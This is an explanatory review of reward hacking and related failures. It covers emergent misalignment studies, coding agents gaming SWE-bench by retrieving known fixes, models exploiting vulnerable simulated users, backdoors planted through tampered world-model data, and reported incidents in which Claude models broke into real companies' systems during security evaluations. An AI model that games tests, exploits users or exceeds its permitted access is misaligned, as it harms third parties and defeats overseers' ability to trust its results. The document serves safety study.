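A model rewarded for cheating on tests might start to misbehave elsewhere, which would be more serious than a hack that stayed inside its training environment and mostly wasted computing time. An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) examined this possibility in environments from the company's production training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that the study found reward hacking in these environments caused broader misalignment,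 both on safety evaluations and in realistic agentic tasks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that hacking can persist even when prompts explicitly forbid it.

Several remedies worked in Anthropic's study, including more varied safety training and a technique called inoculation prompting. Eshuijs and colleagues criticize the study for using closed models and reporting few training details, which makes it hard for others to reproduce the results or know whether they hold for different models.

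Other experiments suggest that the spread from hacking to other misbehavior varies a great deal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI tracked its model o3-mini through reinforcement learning. Deception about tool use increased in the version that learned to hack and decreased in the comparison version. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recorded examples of hacking, and its score on their main measure of misalignment stayed at 0%. On the questions used for that measure, the only warning sign was that a pattern of internal activity they associate with a toxic persona became stronger.

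*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models after training them on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one run. Reward hacking is a related but different kind of bad example, so these proportions may not carry over to it. They do make it unlikely that every model trained on bad code becomes broadly misaligned.

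Whether larger models exploit users more or less can depend on the simulated environment. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the approval of simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84) but more when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81). They traced the reversal to features such as the assigned role and whether the prompt stated a user's vulnerability or the model had to infer it. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result in one environment and the opposite result in another that looks much the same.

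Misbehaviour can also pass from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents built on small open models had learned reward hacking during coding training. Their code, shared memory and written plans led stronger closed models to hack too. Checking only the strongest model in such a system before release could miss this.

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit the spread of reward hacking without removing the hack itself. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Developers hope the model will learn to cheat only when asked. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small test environment for reward hacking, two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly all training attempts with such an instruction. When the researchers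 removed the instruction, the hacking almost disappeared.

Results elsewhere are weaker. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found that inoculation suppressed hacking only partially and inconsistently on coding tasks, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites another study that found partial protection in reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt, regardless of what it says. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found that extra passes through the training data sometimes reduced the effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, citing Anthropic's risk reports, says the company has nevertheless used the technique for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. That seems reasonable as a secondary safeguard, but the faulty reward remains in place, and a model that passes nearly every training task by exploiting a loophole gets little practice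 at doing the tasks properly.

### Better tests

The obvious response is to repair the reward. Cursor could delete the caches along with the code, and developers can write tests that catch the tricks they discover. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* shows how much difference this can make, although in evaluation rather than training. Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks based on real software bugs that had already been fixed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out.

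Cursor then removed the projects' histories and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet rather than from preventing cheating. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. An environment that works well for one generation of models can therefore be exploitable by the next, and a developer who reuses it may mistake improvement at finding answers for improvement at programming.

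Developers also tend to fix exploits only after discovering them. They can close the routes that an audit reveals and block some others in advance by cutting off network access. But tests check only what somebody thought to test, so two programs can pass the same tests even if one is insecure or impossible to maintain. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a better test suite is usually still a hackable proxy, though it may leave only small or hard-to-reach cases in which a worse policy scores higher.

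### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose proxies that work for familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulator where a few automated cars influence the flow, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because when humans drive, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. Training on average speed taught the automated cars to block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

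They therefore define a proxy relative to a *base policy*, such as an imitation of human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The hasty cup robot, with a true reward of 1, would count as hacking if the base policy earned 4 but not if it earned 0.5.

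The new definition leads to a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and let J now be a discounted average per step instead of a sum. Then

[J_true(π) − J_true(base)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. If the new policy spends all its time on things that together took up half of the base policy's time, and does them in the same proportions, χ² is 1. If those things took up a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4. Suppose r is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations with a χ² of 1 must improve the true reward by at least 1.25 × (0.9 − 0.6), or about 0.38 standard deviations. A policy that raises the proxy more, by 1.1, but with a χ² of 4 may lower the true reward, because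 the lower bound on its improvement is 1.25 × (1.1 − 1.2), or about −0.13.

This suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. Developers who train language models on human preferences typically penalize a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities of the new and old policies. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient to show why that can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time, because insulin costs money, stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Visit counts reflect this drift because they include the states that the policy reaches. The χ² measure also penalizes rare behaviour much more steeply than KL does.

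The table shows the median true reward in three of the team's simulators. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
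| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the one on visit counts also achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but little of it in the pandemic simulator. These results use the best penalty strength the team tried, and only someone who knows the true reward can tell which strength is best. The formula for setting the strength requires r, and calculating r also requires the true reward. A developer could estimate r from a sample of carefully judged behaviour, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of those judgements.

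*The Persona Hierarchy Model* shows that a penalty that suppresses reward hacking on coding tasks can also prevent most of the learning. After training with only the task reward, the model hacked in 49.8% of cases under a prompt that matched its training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model because the penalty discouraged change of any kind. The paper's own method reduced hacking and kept the gain in accuracy. This result is promising, but so far only the method's inventors have reported it.

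### Whether training will find the hack

A reversed pair of policies arguably does no harm unless training reaches it, and Skalse and colleagues agree that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any such reversal, even one in which the better policy is extremely unlikely, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change along the way. Their theorem doesn't give the probability that a given training run will go wrong, so citing it as a forecast is a misuse.

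Only observation can show that hacking is common. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI. Together with Composer 2.5 and the 49.8% rate, these findings make the objection weak for coding agents, whose environments contain many files and tools they can exploit. The objection is stronger for a robot with a few simple movements and a short task.

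The training method also affects which exploits an agent finds, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model produce five answers to the same prompt and learn from the differences in reward between them. Earlier safety training offers some protection here, because an exploit that the model almost never produces will rarely be among the five answers. They contrast this with a method that collects 160 answers across many prompts and trains on the ten best and ten worst. With that method, an exploit that appears only once can rank among the ten best and be reinforced.

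This protection can fail late in training. In one of their models, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, exploitation did not increase during the first half of life-coach training but then rose sharply, ending higher than in two smaller models that had started exploiting users earlier. A developer who checked the model halfway through would have judged it safe. Composer 2.5's workarounds likewise became more sophisticated as the model grew more capable, so a clean audit early in a training run is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the final weeks.

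## Exploiting the errors of a learned world model

A learned world model can mispredict the consequences of an agent's actions, so an agent that trains in one may learn a trick that works only because of a prediction error. The trick then fails on a real robot, even if the reward was exactly what the designer wanted. By contrast, when Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, the signature was genuine. The environment had computed the consequences of the model's actions correctly, and only the reward was faulty.

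### Training on imagined rollouts

In an *imagined rollout*, a world model generates everything the policy observes. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for robots. The run starts from recorded camera images. Given the current image and a written instruction, the policy proposes eight small movements. From these movements and five frames (a fixed reference frame and the four most recent ones), the world model generates the next eight frames. The last four of those become the new recent frames, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. A separate reward model judges from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights as it would with any other simulator.

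From the second cycle on, the world model predicts from its own output, so a small error in one batch of frames carries over into the next. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors grow in several video models of a robot arm. Their own model's error on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better, rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. They also attribute errors to changes in the policy during training, which move its actions away from those in the recordings, so the world model has to predict the results of movements it has rarely or never seen.

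Training also favours policies whose results the world model overestimates. Suppose the cup robot can choose among many combinations of route and grip, all worth 0.6 in reality. The world model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates average 0.6, but training keeps the option with the highest estimate. The more options it searches, the larger the overestimate tends to be. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average among 10 options and about 0.92 among 1,000.

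In this example, the winner is no worse than the others. In practice, a world model's errors tend to be largest for behaviour that the recordings don't contain, and some of that behaviour is bad. The model will underrate some policies that behave in these ways and overrate others, and training discards the underrated ones and keeps the overrated ones. In a real environment, an overrated action soon does worse than expected and the next update makes it less probable, but inside the world model the same action succeeds every time. The robot may not need the world model after training, but its policy can retain the model's biases, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*.

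### A correct reward with the wrong consequences

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives this failure a formal definition, modelled on the definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues. Let J_real(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the real environment and J_model(π) its value in the world model, with the same reward function in both. The world model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

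J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In words, the policy that scores higher in the model scores lower in reality. The careful and hasty cup robots from the beginning can serve as an example, with a discount factor of 0.99. We assume here that the reward measures exactly what the owner wants, which is an intact cup on the table as soon as possible. The hasty robot takes half as long as the careful one but smashes the cup in half its runs. All the recordings show people carrying cups slowly, so the world model predicts that a cup stays in the hand at any speed.

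| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |
| Hasty | 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30 | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 |

Reward hacking exploits a difference between the specified reward and what the developer wants, whereas model exploitation exploits a difference between the learned world model and reality. A developer can often tell them apart by repeating the behaviour in the real environment, where a reward hack still earns a high reward and a model exploit does not. The boat that circled for power-ups would collect them just as well in a second copy of the game. The hasty robot delivers every cup in its world model but fails with real cups, and no change to the delivery reward would have made the model predict that cups slip.

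The two problems are still related mathematically. For every exploitable world model, the paper constructs a second reward function that ranks the same two policies differently from the original one in the real environment. The converse does not hold. If one function rewards only pressing the left button and another rewards only pressing the right one, the pair is hackable, but no error about what the buttons do can change either score.

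The definition also covers hand-written simulators, but it does not cover every harmful prediction. Exploitation in the strict sense requires the model to rank a worse policy above a better one. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) includes among its examples of model exploitation a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. That case arguably shows only a vehicle acting on a wrong picture of its surroundings.

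### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

According to the main theorem, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order, or unless all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality. An imperfect model can still rank them correctly, for example if it slightly understates every policy's success. But errors in a model trained on recordings are rarely that uniform.

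The proof by Skalse and colleagues does not carry over directly, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but nonlinear in the probabilities of what happens next. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore compares how a policy's value changes in reality and in the world model when its action probabilities change slightly. At each policy, one direction of change increases value fastest in reality, and one does so in the model. If these directions differ even slightly, some small change improves the policy in one and makes it worse in the other. The policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair. Avoiding such pairs requires the two directions to coincide at every policy where both exist, and the paper proves that reality and the model then rank all policies identically.

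As with reward hacking, restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. Restricting it to a finite set of policies helps less than it does for rewards, because the guarantee that a safe proxy reward exists on such a set doesn't carry over to world models. The paper leaves open when a similar guarantee might hold. Its counterexample is not very alarming, though, because it is a small task in which every possible world model ranks three policies in the same order, so none of the models can be exploited.

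Like the theorem on reward hacking, this one doesn't limit how large or small the misrankings are. A model could be exploitable because it reverses the ranking of two policies whose values differ only in the ninth decimal place.

### The safe horizon

The paper therefore adds a tolerance e. A model is *e-exploitable* if one policy is better than another by more than e in reality but worse by more than e in the model. Whether this can happen depends on d, the model's largest error over all states and actions. The error for a given state and action is the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no next state is possible under both.

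It also depends on how far ahead the policy looks. With discount factor γ, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy set allows a misranking larger than e as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = ( (1 + e) + √( (1 − e)² + 4e/d ) ) / 2

For e = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. A worst-case error of d = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps and d = 0.0001 gives 101, so the error must fall by a factor of 100 for an agent to plan roughly ten times as far.

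The derivation starts from a known bound on how much a model can misjudge one policy. With effective horizon h, the error in its value is at most

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d)

If one policy is better than another by more than e in reality but worse by more than e in the model, the model's estimate for at least one of them must be off by more than e. Setting the bound equal to e and solving for h gives the formula.

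A simple case shows where the bound comes from. A robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and it can walk down either of two corridors. One is safe, but in the other each step carries a 1% risk of falling down a stairwell, after which the robot earns nothing. The world model has the corridors swapped, so d is 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe corridor is worth 11 and the dangerous one 10, but the model ranks the dangerous corridor higher by 1. At any longer horizon, the misranking exceeds the tolerance. The paper uses a case of this form to prove that no better general formula exists.

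The tolerance has to suit the task. The cup robot earns at most 1 per run, so with e = 1 the guarantee would rule out nothing. If the owner accepts misrankings of up to 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the formula requires a worst-case error of at most about five in a million.

No developer could confirm such a figure for a household. The worst case covers every state and action, including those in no test set, and a single absurd prediction can raise d to 1. At that value, the safe horizon for e = 1 is two steps. The theory also assumes finite numbers of states and actions and a fully observed state. Camera images meet neither condition in practice, and with continuous positions the total variation distance can count a prediction as completely wrong when it places a cup one millimetre off.

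Exceeding the safe horizon H doesn't necessarily mean that exploitation will occur, because H is a worst-case guarantee. The paper compares the theorem's bound with the actual misranking for pairs of small artificial models at γ = 0.9. In one pair with a worst-case error of d = 0.81, the largest misranking was 0.66, while the theorem ruled out only those above 8.79. Another pair had a smaller worst-case error, 0.64, but a far larger misranking, 4.35. Exploitation depends on where the errors lie and whether training leads the policy there, which only experiments can show.

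### Fireballs that never came

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known early example. It used a task in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average over 100 runs exceeds 750, or about 20 seconds.

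Their world model had two parts. One compressed each screen image into a short list of numbers. The other, a recurrent network, assigned probabilities to possible next lists based on the current list, the player's action and a memory of earlier events. Sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produced a playable imitation of the game, which they called a dream. They then trained a very small controller inside the dream with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants and keeps the better ones.

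In the first attempts, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the learned model from firing at all. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it could also extinguish fireballs in flight, which the real game doesn't allow. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy fails in the real game because it leads to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

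They responded by making the dream less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampled predictions are, and raising it made the dream harder and its flaws harder to exploit reliably. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that a controller trained this way survived an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, well above both the required 750 and its own score inside the dream. Controllers that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game.

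The remedy works much like domain randomisation, since a policy can't rely on an error that is present only some of the time. A policy that does much better in the dream than in reality may be exploiting the model's errors, but the result also shows that a difference between the two is not in itself a sign of exploitation.

### The box that jumped into the hand

World models have since become far more realistic, but policies still find their errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The policy learned from scratch inside a 1.4-billion-parameter world model, which the team had trained on 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot.

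The policy learned to earn reward without grasping anything. In one imagined rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance while the box slid towards it. A reward model that receives only frames is unlikely to catch this, because a box that teleported into a hand can look just like one that the hand picked up.

The team then used the exploits to find where the model needed more data. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the world model further on the old and new recordings together. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data, with between 0.19 and 1.00 hours per round. The retrained model no longer produced these particular effects in the rollouts the team shows. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to find badly predicted situations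 before a policy did.

A policy trained in the patched model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 7, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded in only 1 after training in the same world model. These figures compare training methods and do not isolate the effect of the patching. They show that a policy can learn a delicate task entirely in a repaired model and then perform it on a real robot. Each round also replaced the reward predictor, so some of the improvement may come from better reward predictions rather than more accurate physics.

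The same study also describes a failure that could occur even with an accurate world model. In a task where a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, PPO at first got stuck repeatedly approaching and avoiding the cube to collect small rewards, which it could also do with a real cube. More accurate predictions would not have fixed this, and Amigo and colleagues had to lengthen the training episodes instead.

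Patching the world model requires running a policy on a real robot after training has selected that policy for exploiting the model's errors about physics. If the robot is trying to pick up a box from a table, it will probably just fail to grasp it. With a delivery van or a surgical robot, this could be too dangerous, and developers would need to find the errors some other way.

### Penalties for uncertainty

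A common alternative is to keep the policy away from situations the world model doesn't know well. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, both do this. In MOPO, the training program subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how uncertain the model is about action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One way to estimate u is to train several world models on the same recordings from different random starting weights and measure how far their predictions diverge. The predictions tend to diverge more where data is scarce. MOReL is a stricter method. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it as turning highly uncertain transitions into dead ends, with strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

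For the cup robot, several models trained only on slow deliveries may well disagree about what happens to a cup at high speed. The hasty policy scored 0.61 in the world model against 0.37 for the other policy, so a penalty for disagreement that lowers its score by more than 0.24 over the run restores the correct ranking. The same penalty would also apply to a new grip that is faster and safer, because nobody had recorded it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider such methods effective in some settings but object that they limit generalization, which is one of the main reasons for using a world model.

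A penalty also fails if the models are confidently wrong. Amigo and colleagues tested this on the G1 by sampling eight predictions for each of 64 recorded runs and comparing the spread of the predictions with their error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for their large model but only 0.275 for a smaller one, whose predictions agreed with one another far more closely than they agreed with reality. A penalty based on that spread would have been too weak. Policies trained with the small model as their simulator failed in all 10 real attempts at each of the study's three tasks.

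### Shorter rollouts and fresher models

If errors build up over time, starting closer to the difficult part of a task should help. Jiang and colleagues begin some of their imagined rollouts near the critical moments, especially those where the current policy has failed. The policy can then practise the last few centimetres of a grasp without the world model having to generate the whole approach first. This is similar to the safe-horizon result, although the method shortens the predicted sequence and does not change the discount factor.

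They combine this with a more stable video model and update the world model once, after a first phase of training, using new runs collected with the improved policy. The table shows success rates in percent on four groups of LIBERO tasks. Each of the three training methods started from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task and received 2,500 runs in LIBERO itself for each group.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
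|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Trial and error in LIBERO | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO (fixed world model) | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO, an earlier method that uses a world model as if it were an ordinary simulator, did not improve success on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. WoVR more than doubled the success rate on those tasks, though it still failed in almost two out of three attempts. When the starting policy had been trained on all the demonstrations, WoVR raised the average success rate from 88.1% to 96.0%. These tests used a simulator in place of the real world, and a simulator is probably easier for a world model to imitate than a real kitchen.

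These scores are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the shorter rollouts contribute. A world model trained on an early policy's behaviour may be unreliable for evaluating a later policy, and a rerun of WoVR by Chen and colleagues hints that updating the model helps. They trained the world model once and did not update it, and WoVR averaged 60.9% on the first three groups of tasks, compared with about 81% in the original results. The rerun also stopped after 200 training steps, so the missing update may not explain the whole difference.

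### Asking which rollout looks real

Fresh recordings are sometimes expensive or dangerous to collect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose to repair the model with human judgement instead. Most people can't demonstrate how to operate an industrial robot, but they can see at once that a box should not fly. In this approach, a person looks at two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. The probability that the person prefers rollout A to rollout B is modelled as

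P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to the rollout's sequence of states, given its actions. Training adjusts the world model so that the preferred rollouts become more probable under it.

The wording of the question put to human raters strongly affects their labels. If a simulated robot crosses a maze by passing through a wall, raters asked to compare realism will reject that rollout, but raters asked to compare performance may prefer it because it reaches the goal faster, and their labels then reinforce the exploit.

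A label that only picks one of two rollouts contains very little information about physics. Learning simple environments from scratch took about a million of these labels to reach roughly the accuracy achieved with 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from an existing model and requests labels only for situations where several versions of that model disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when situations were chosen at random. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted labels improved the model, while labels for random situations made it worse.

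These results are early. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied the labels instead of people, so the experiments don't test how reliably humans spot such errors. The maze experiment also measured only prediction accuracy and uncertainty, and didn't show that a new policy can no longer find an exploit. The theorem implies that a model with 97% of its transitions right will usually still be exploitable, and training steers the policy toward the remaining 3%.

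### Hallucination scores

Chen and colleagues leave the world model as it is and reduce the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. To build their detector, they had the world model predict the results of recorded actions and compared the generated clips with what the camera had really seen. The comparison covered depth, motion, visual content and image quality. They then trained a network to estimate the combined mismatch from the generated clip, the actions and two earlier frames, so that it also works in imagined rollouts, where no real footage exists. During training,

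adjusted reward = (1 − α × hallucination score) × reward

On 50 human-labelled clips, the detector scored a hallucinated clip higher than one without hallucinations in about 94% of comparisons. A measure of image quality alone did so in 31%, which is worse than guessing. A developer who judges a world model by how sharp its images look may therefore miss its hallucinations.

With α = 0.3, average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 60.9% to 63.7%. The gain came mostly from one group, which improved from 69.2% to 77.2%, while the Goal group fell from 64.0% to 61.6%. Setting α to 1 raised the Goal group to 66.2%, but a developer has to know the real success rates to choose the right value. On a real G1 robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two household tasks, against 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. These differences are too small to be strong evidence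 that the method works better.

A mild penalty may not be enough. With α = 0.3, even a completely hallucinated success keeps at least 70% of its reward, so training will still favor it over an accurately simulated failure with zero reward. At α = 1, a full hallucination earns nothing, but the penalty also cancels much of the reward for useful rollouts with minor visual flaws. The detector is also a learned model, and a policy trained against it for long enough might find hallucinations that it misses.

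### Tampering with a world model's inputs

The errors discussed so far were accidental, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. Robot developers often obtain recordings from outside suppliers and use a world model to generate more training data from them. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* that a supplier could alter these recordings in ways people would not notice. The altered recordings still showed safe behaviour, but the world model generated unsafe or distorted rollouts from them. A policy trained on those rollouts can acquire a *backdoor*, meaning that it behaves normally until a particular object comes into view and then does what the attacker chose.

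The team carried the attack through to a trained policy in one simple simulated navigation task. Without the trigger object, the compromised policies performed as well as ordinary ones, so a standard performance test would not have revealed the problem. For larger world models, including one trained on real robot footage, the researchers showed only that tampering could change the generated predictions. The poor quality of the generated material, in which objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, hindered their attempts to go further. They also assumed that the attacker had full access to the world model, which is realistic for openly published models but less so for private ones.

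Even this limited result undermines the common safeguard of inspecting training data before use. A developer who checks only the purchased recordings would find nothing wrong, because the unsafe behaviour first appears in what the world model generates. Developers can also check the generated rollouts, but the existing filters that Rathbun and colleagues tried were unreliable or had no effect. The models were also easier to manipulate in scenes unlike their training data. Developers who use world models to check an agent's actions have the same problem, since a manipulated prediction could make a dangerous action look safe.

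## Taking the real world for a simulation

An agent can mistake a real system for a simulation. Unlike an agent with a faulty world model, it may correctly predict what its action will do but wrongly believe that no one will suffer the effects. Suppose the cup robot has learned in simulation that the quickest way past a closed door is to ram it, because simulated doors are intact again in the next rollout. If it mistakes a customer's hallway for a simulated one, it will ram a real door, even though it correctly predicts that the door will break.

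An agent can mistake the real world for a simulation only if its choices depend on some estimate of whether its surroundings are real. A simple policy network without such an estimate would ram doors in both simulation and reality, because its reward didn't penalize doing so. Agents built on language models are more likely to make this mistake. They work in many settings, follow instructions that describe those settings, and often write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is evidence, though not proof, of what they believe.

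An agent can more easily mistake the real world for a simulation when the two look alike, as when a real hallway looks just like the simulated ones. Ordinary distribution shift, by contrast, causes trouble because a situation is unlike the ones in training. The two problems also differ in whether telling the agent the truth helps. A robot that rams doors only because it considers them simulated should stop when somebody tells it that they are real, whereas a robot that slips on a waxed floor will still slip after being told that the floor is real.

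Unlike taking the real world for a simulation, taking real use for a test tends to make an agent more careful, because it thinks somebody is grading it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term *evaluation awareness* when a system detects that it is being evaluated. An agent can correctly detect an evaluation and still do real harm if it wrongly assumes that everything it can reach is part of the test.

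### An argument in three premises

The argument that training in simulators could lead to real harm of this kind runs as follows:

1. Bold trial and error costs nothing in a simulated environment, so training rarely discourages it and often rewards it.
2. How boldly an agent acts depends on whether it believes that the consequences are real.
3. A realistic simulator is hard to tell apart from reality.

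An agent can therefore do real harm while doing what it was trained to do, with no lack of skill and no hostile goal.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the false belief has to be. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to its surroundings being real, g what it gains from an action, and c the harm the action does if they are real. An agent that weighs one against the other goes ahead when

g > p · c, or equivalently p < g / c

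If the harm from an action would be 100 times as large as the gain, the agent should act only when it is more than 99% sure that it is in a simulation. An agent that does serious damage is therefore either extremely confident that it is in a simulation or gives the harm too little weight. Better information would help if the agent is overconfident, but it wouldn't make the agent give more weight to harm.

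Training could also make an agent's false belief that it is in a simulation look reasonable. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments an agent has worked in were simulated, and it now observes something 100 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds of a simulation fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. This calculation is sound for the training environments but fails on a customer's computer, because nearly everything there is real. Even so, 91% is well below the 99% in the example above.

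### Intrusions during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the closest thing to a real case. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

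Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm involved in the tests. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

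The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

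Anthropic judged at the time that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information, and they did what the exercise asked. Security tests often include realistic details, so realism was not clear evidence that a target was real. Only the newest model stopped unprompted, which would fit a trend towards better judgement, but Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. In an interview for *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), security researcher Charlie Eriksen welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests in real time.

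All of these runs evaluated models that had already been trained. They show how the models acted when a prompt gave them false information, but do not show that training in simulators caused the belief.

### Whether the models believed what they wrote

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also revised its July interpretation, and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It concedes that the models' stated beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what they actually believed.

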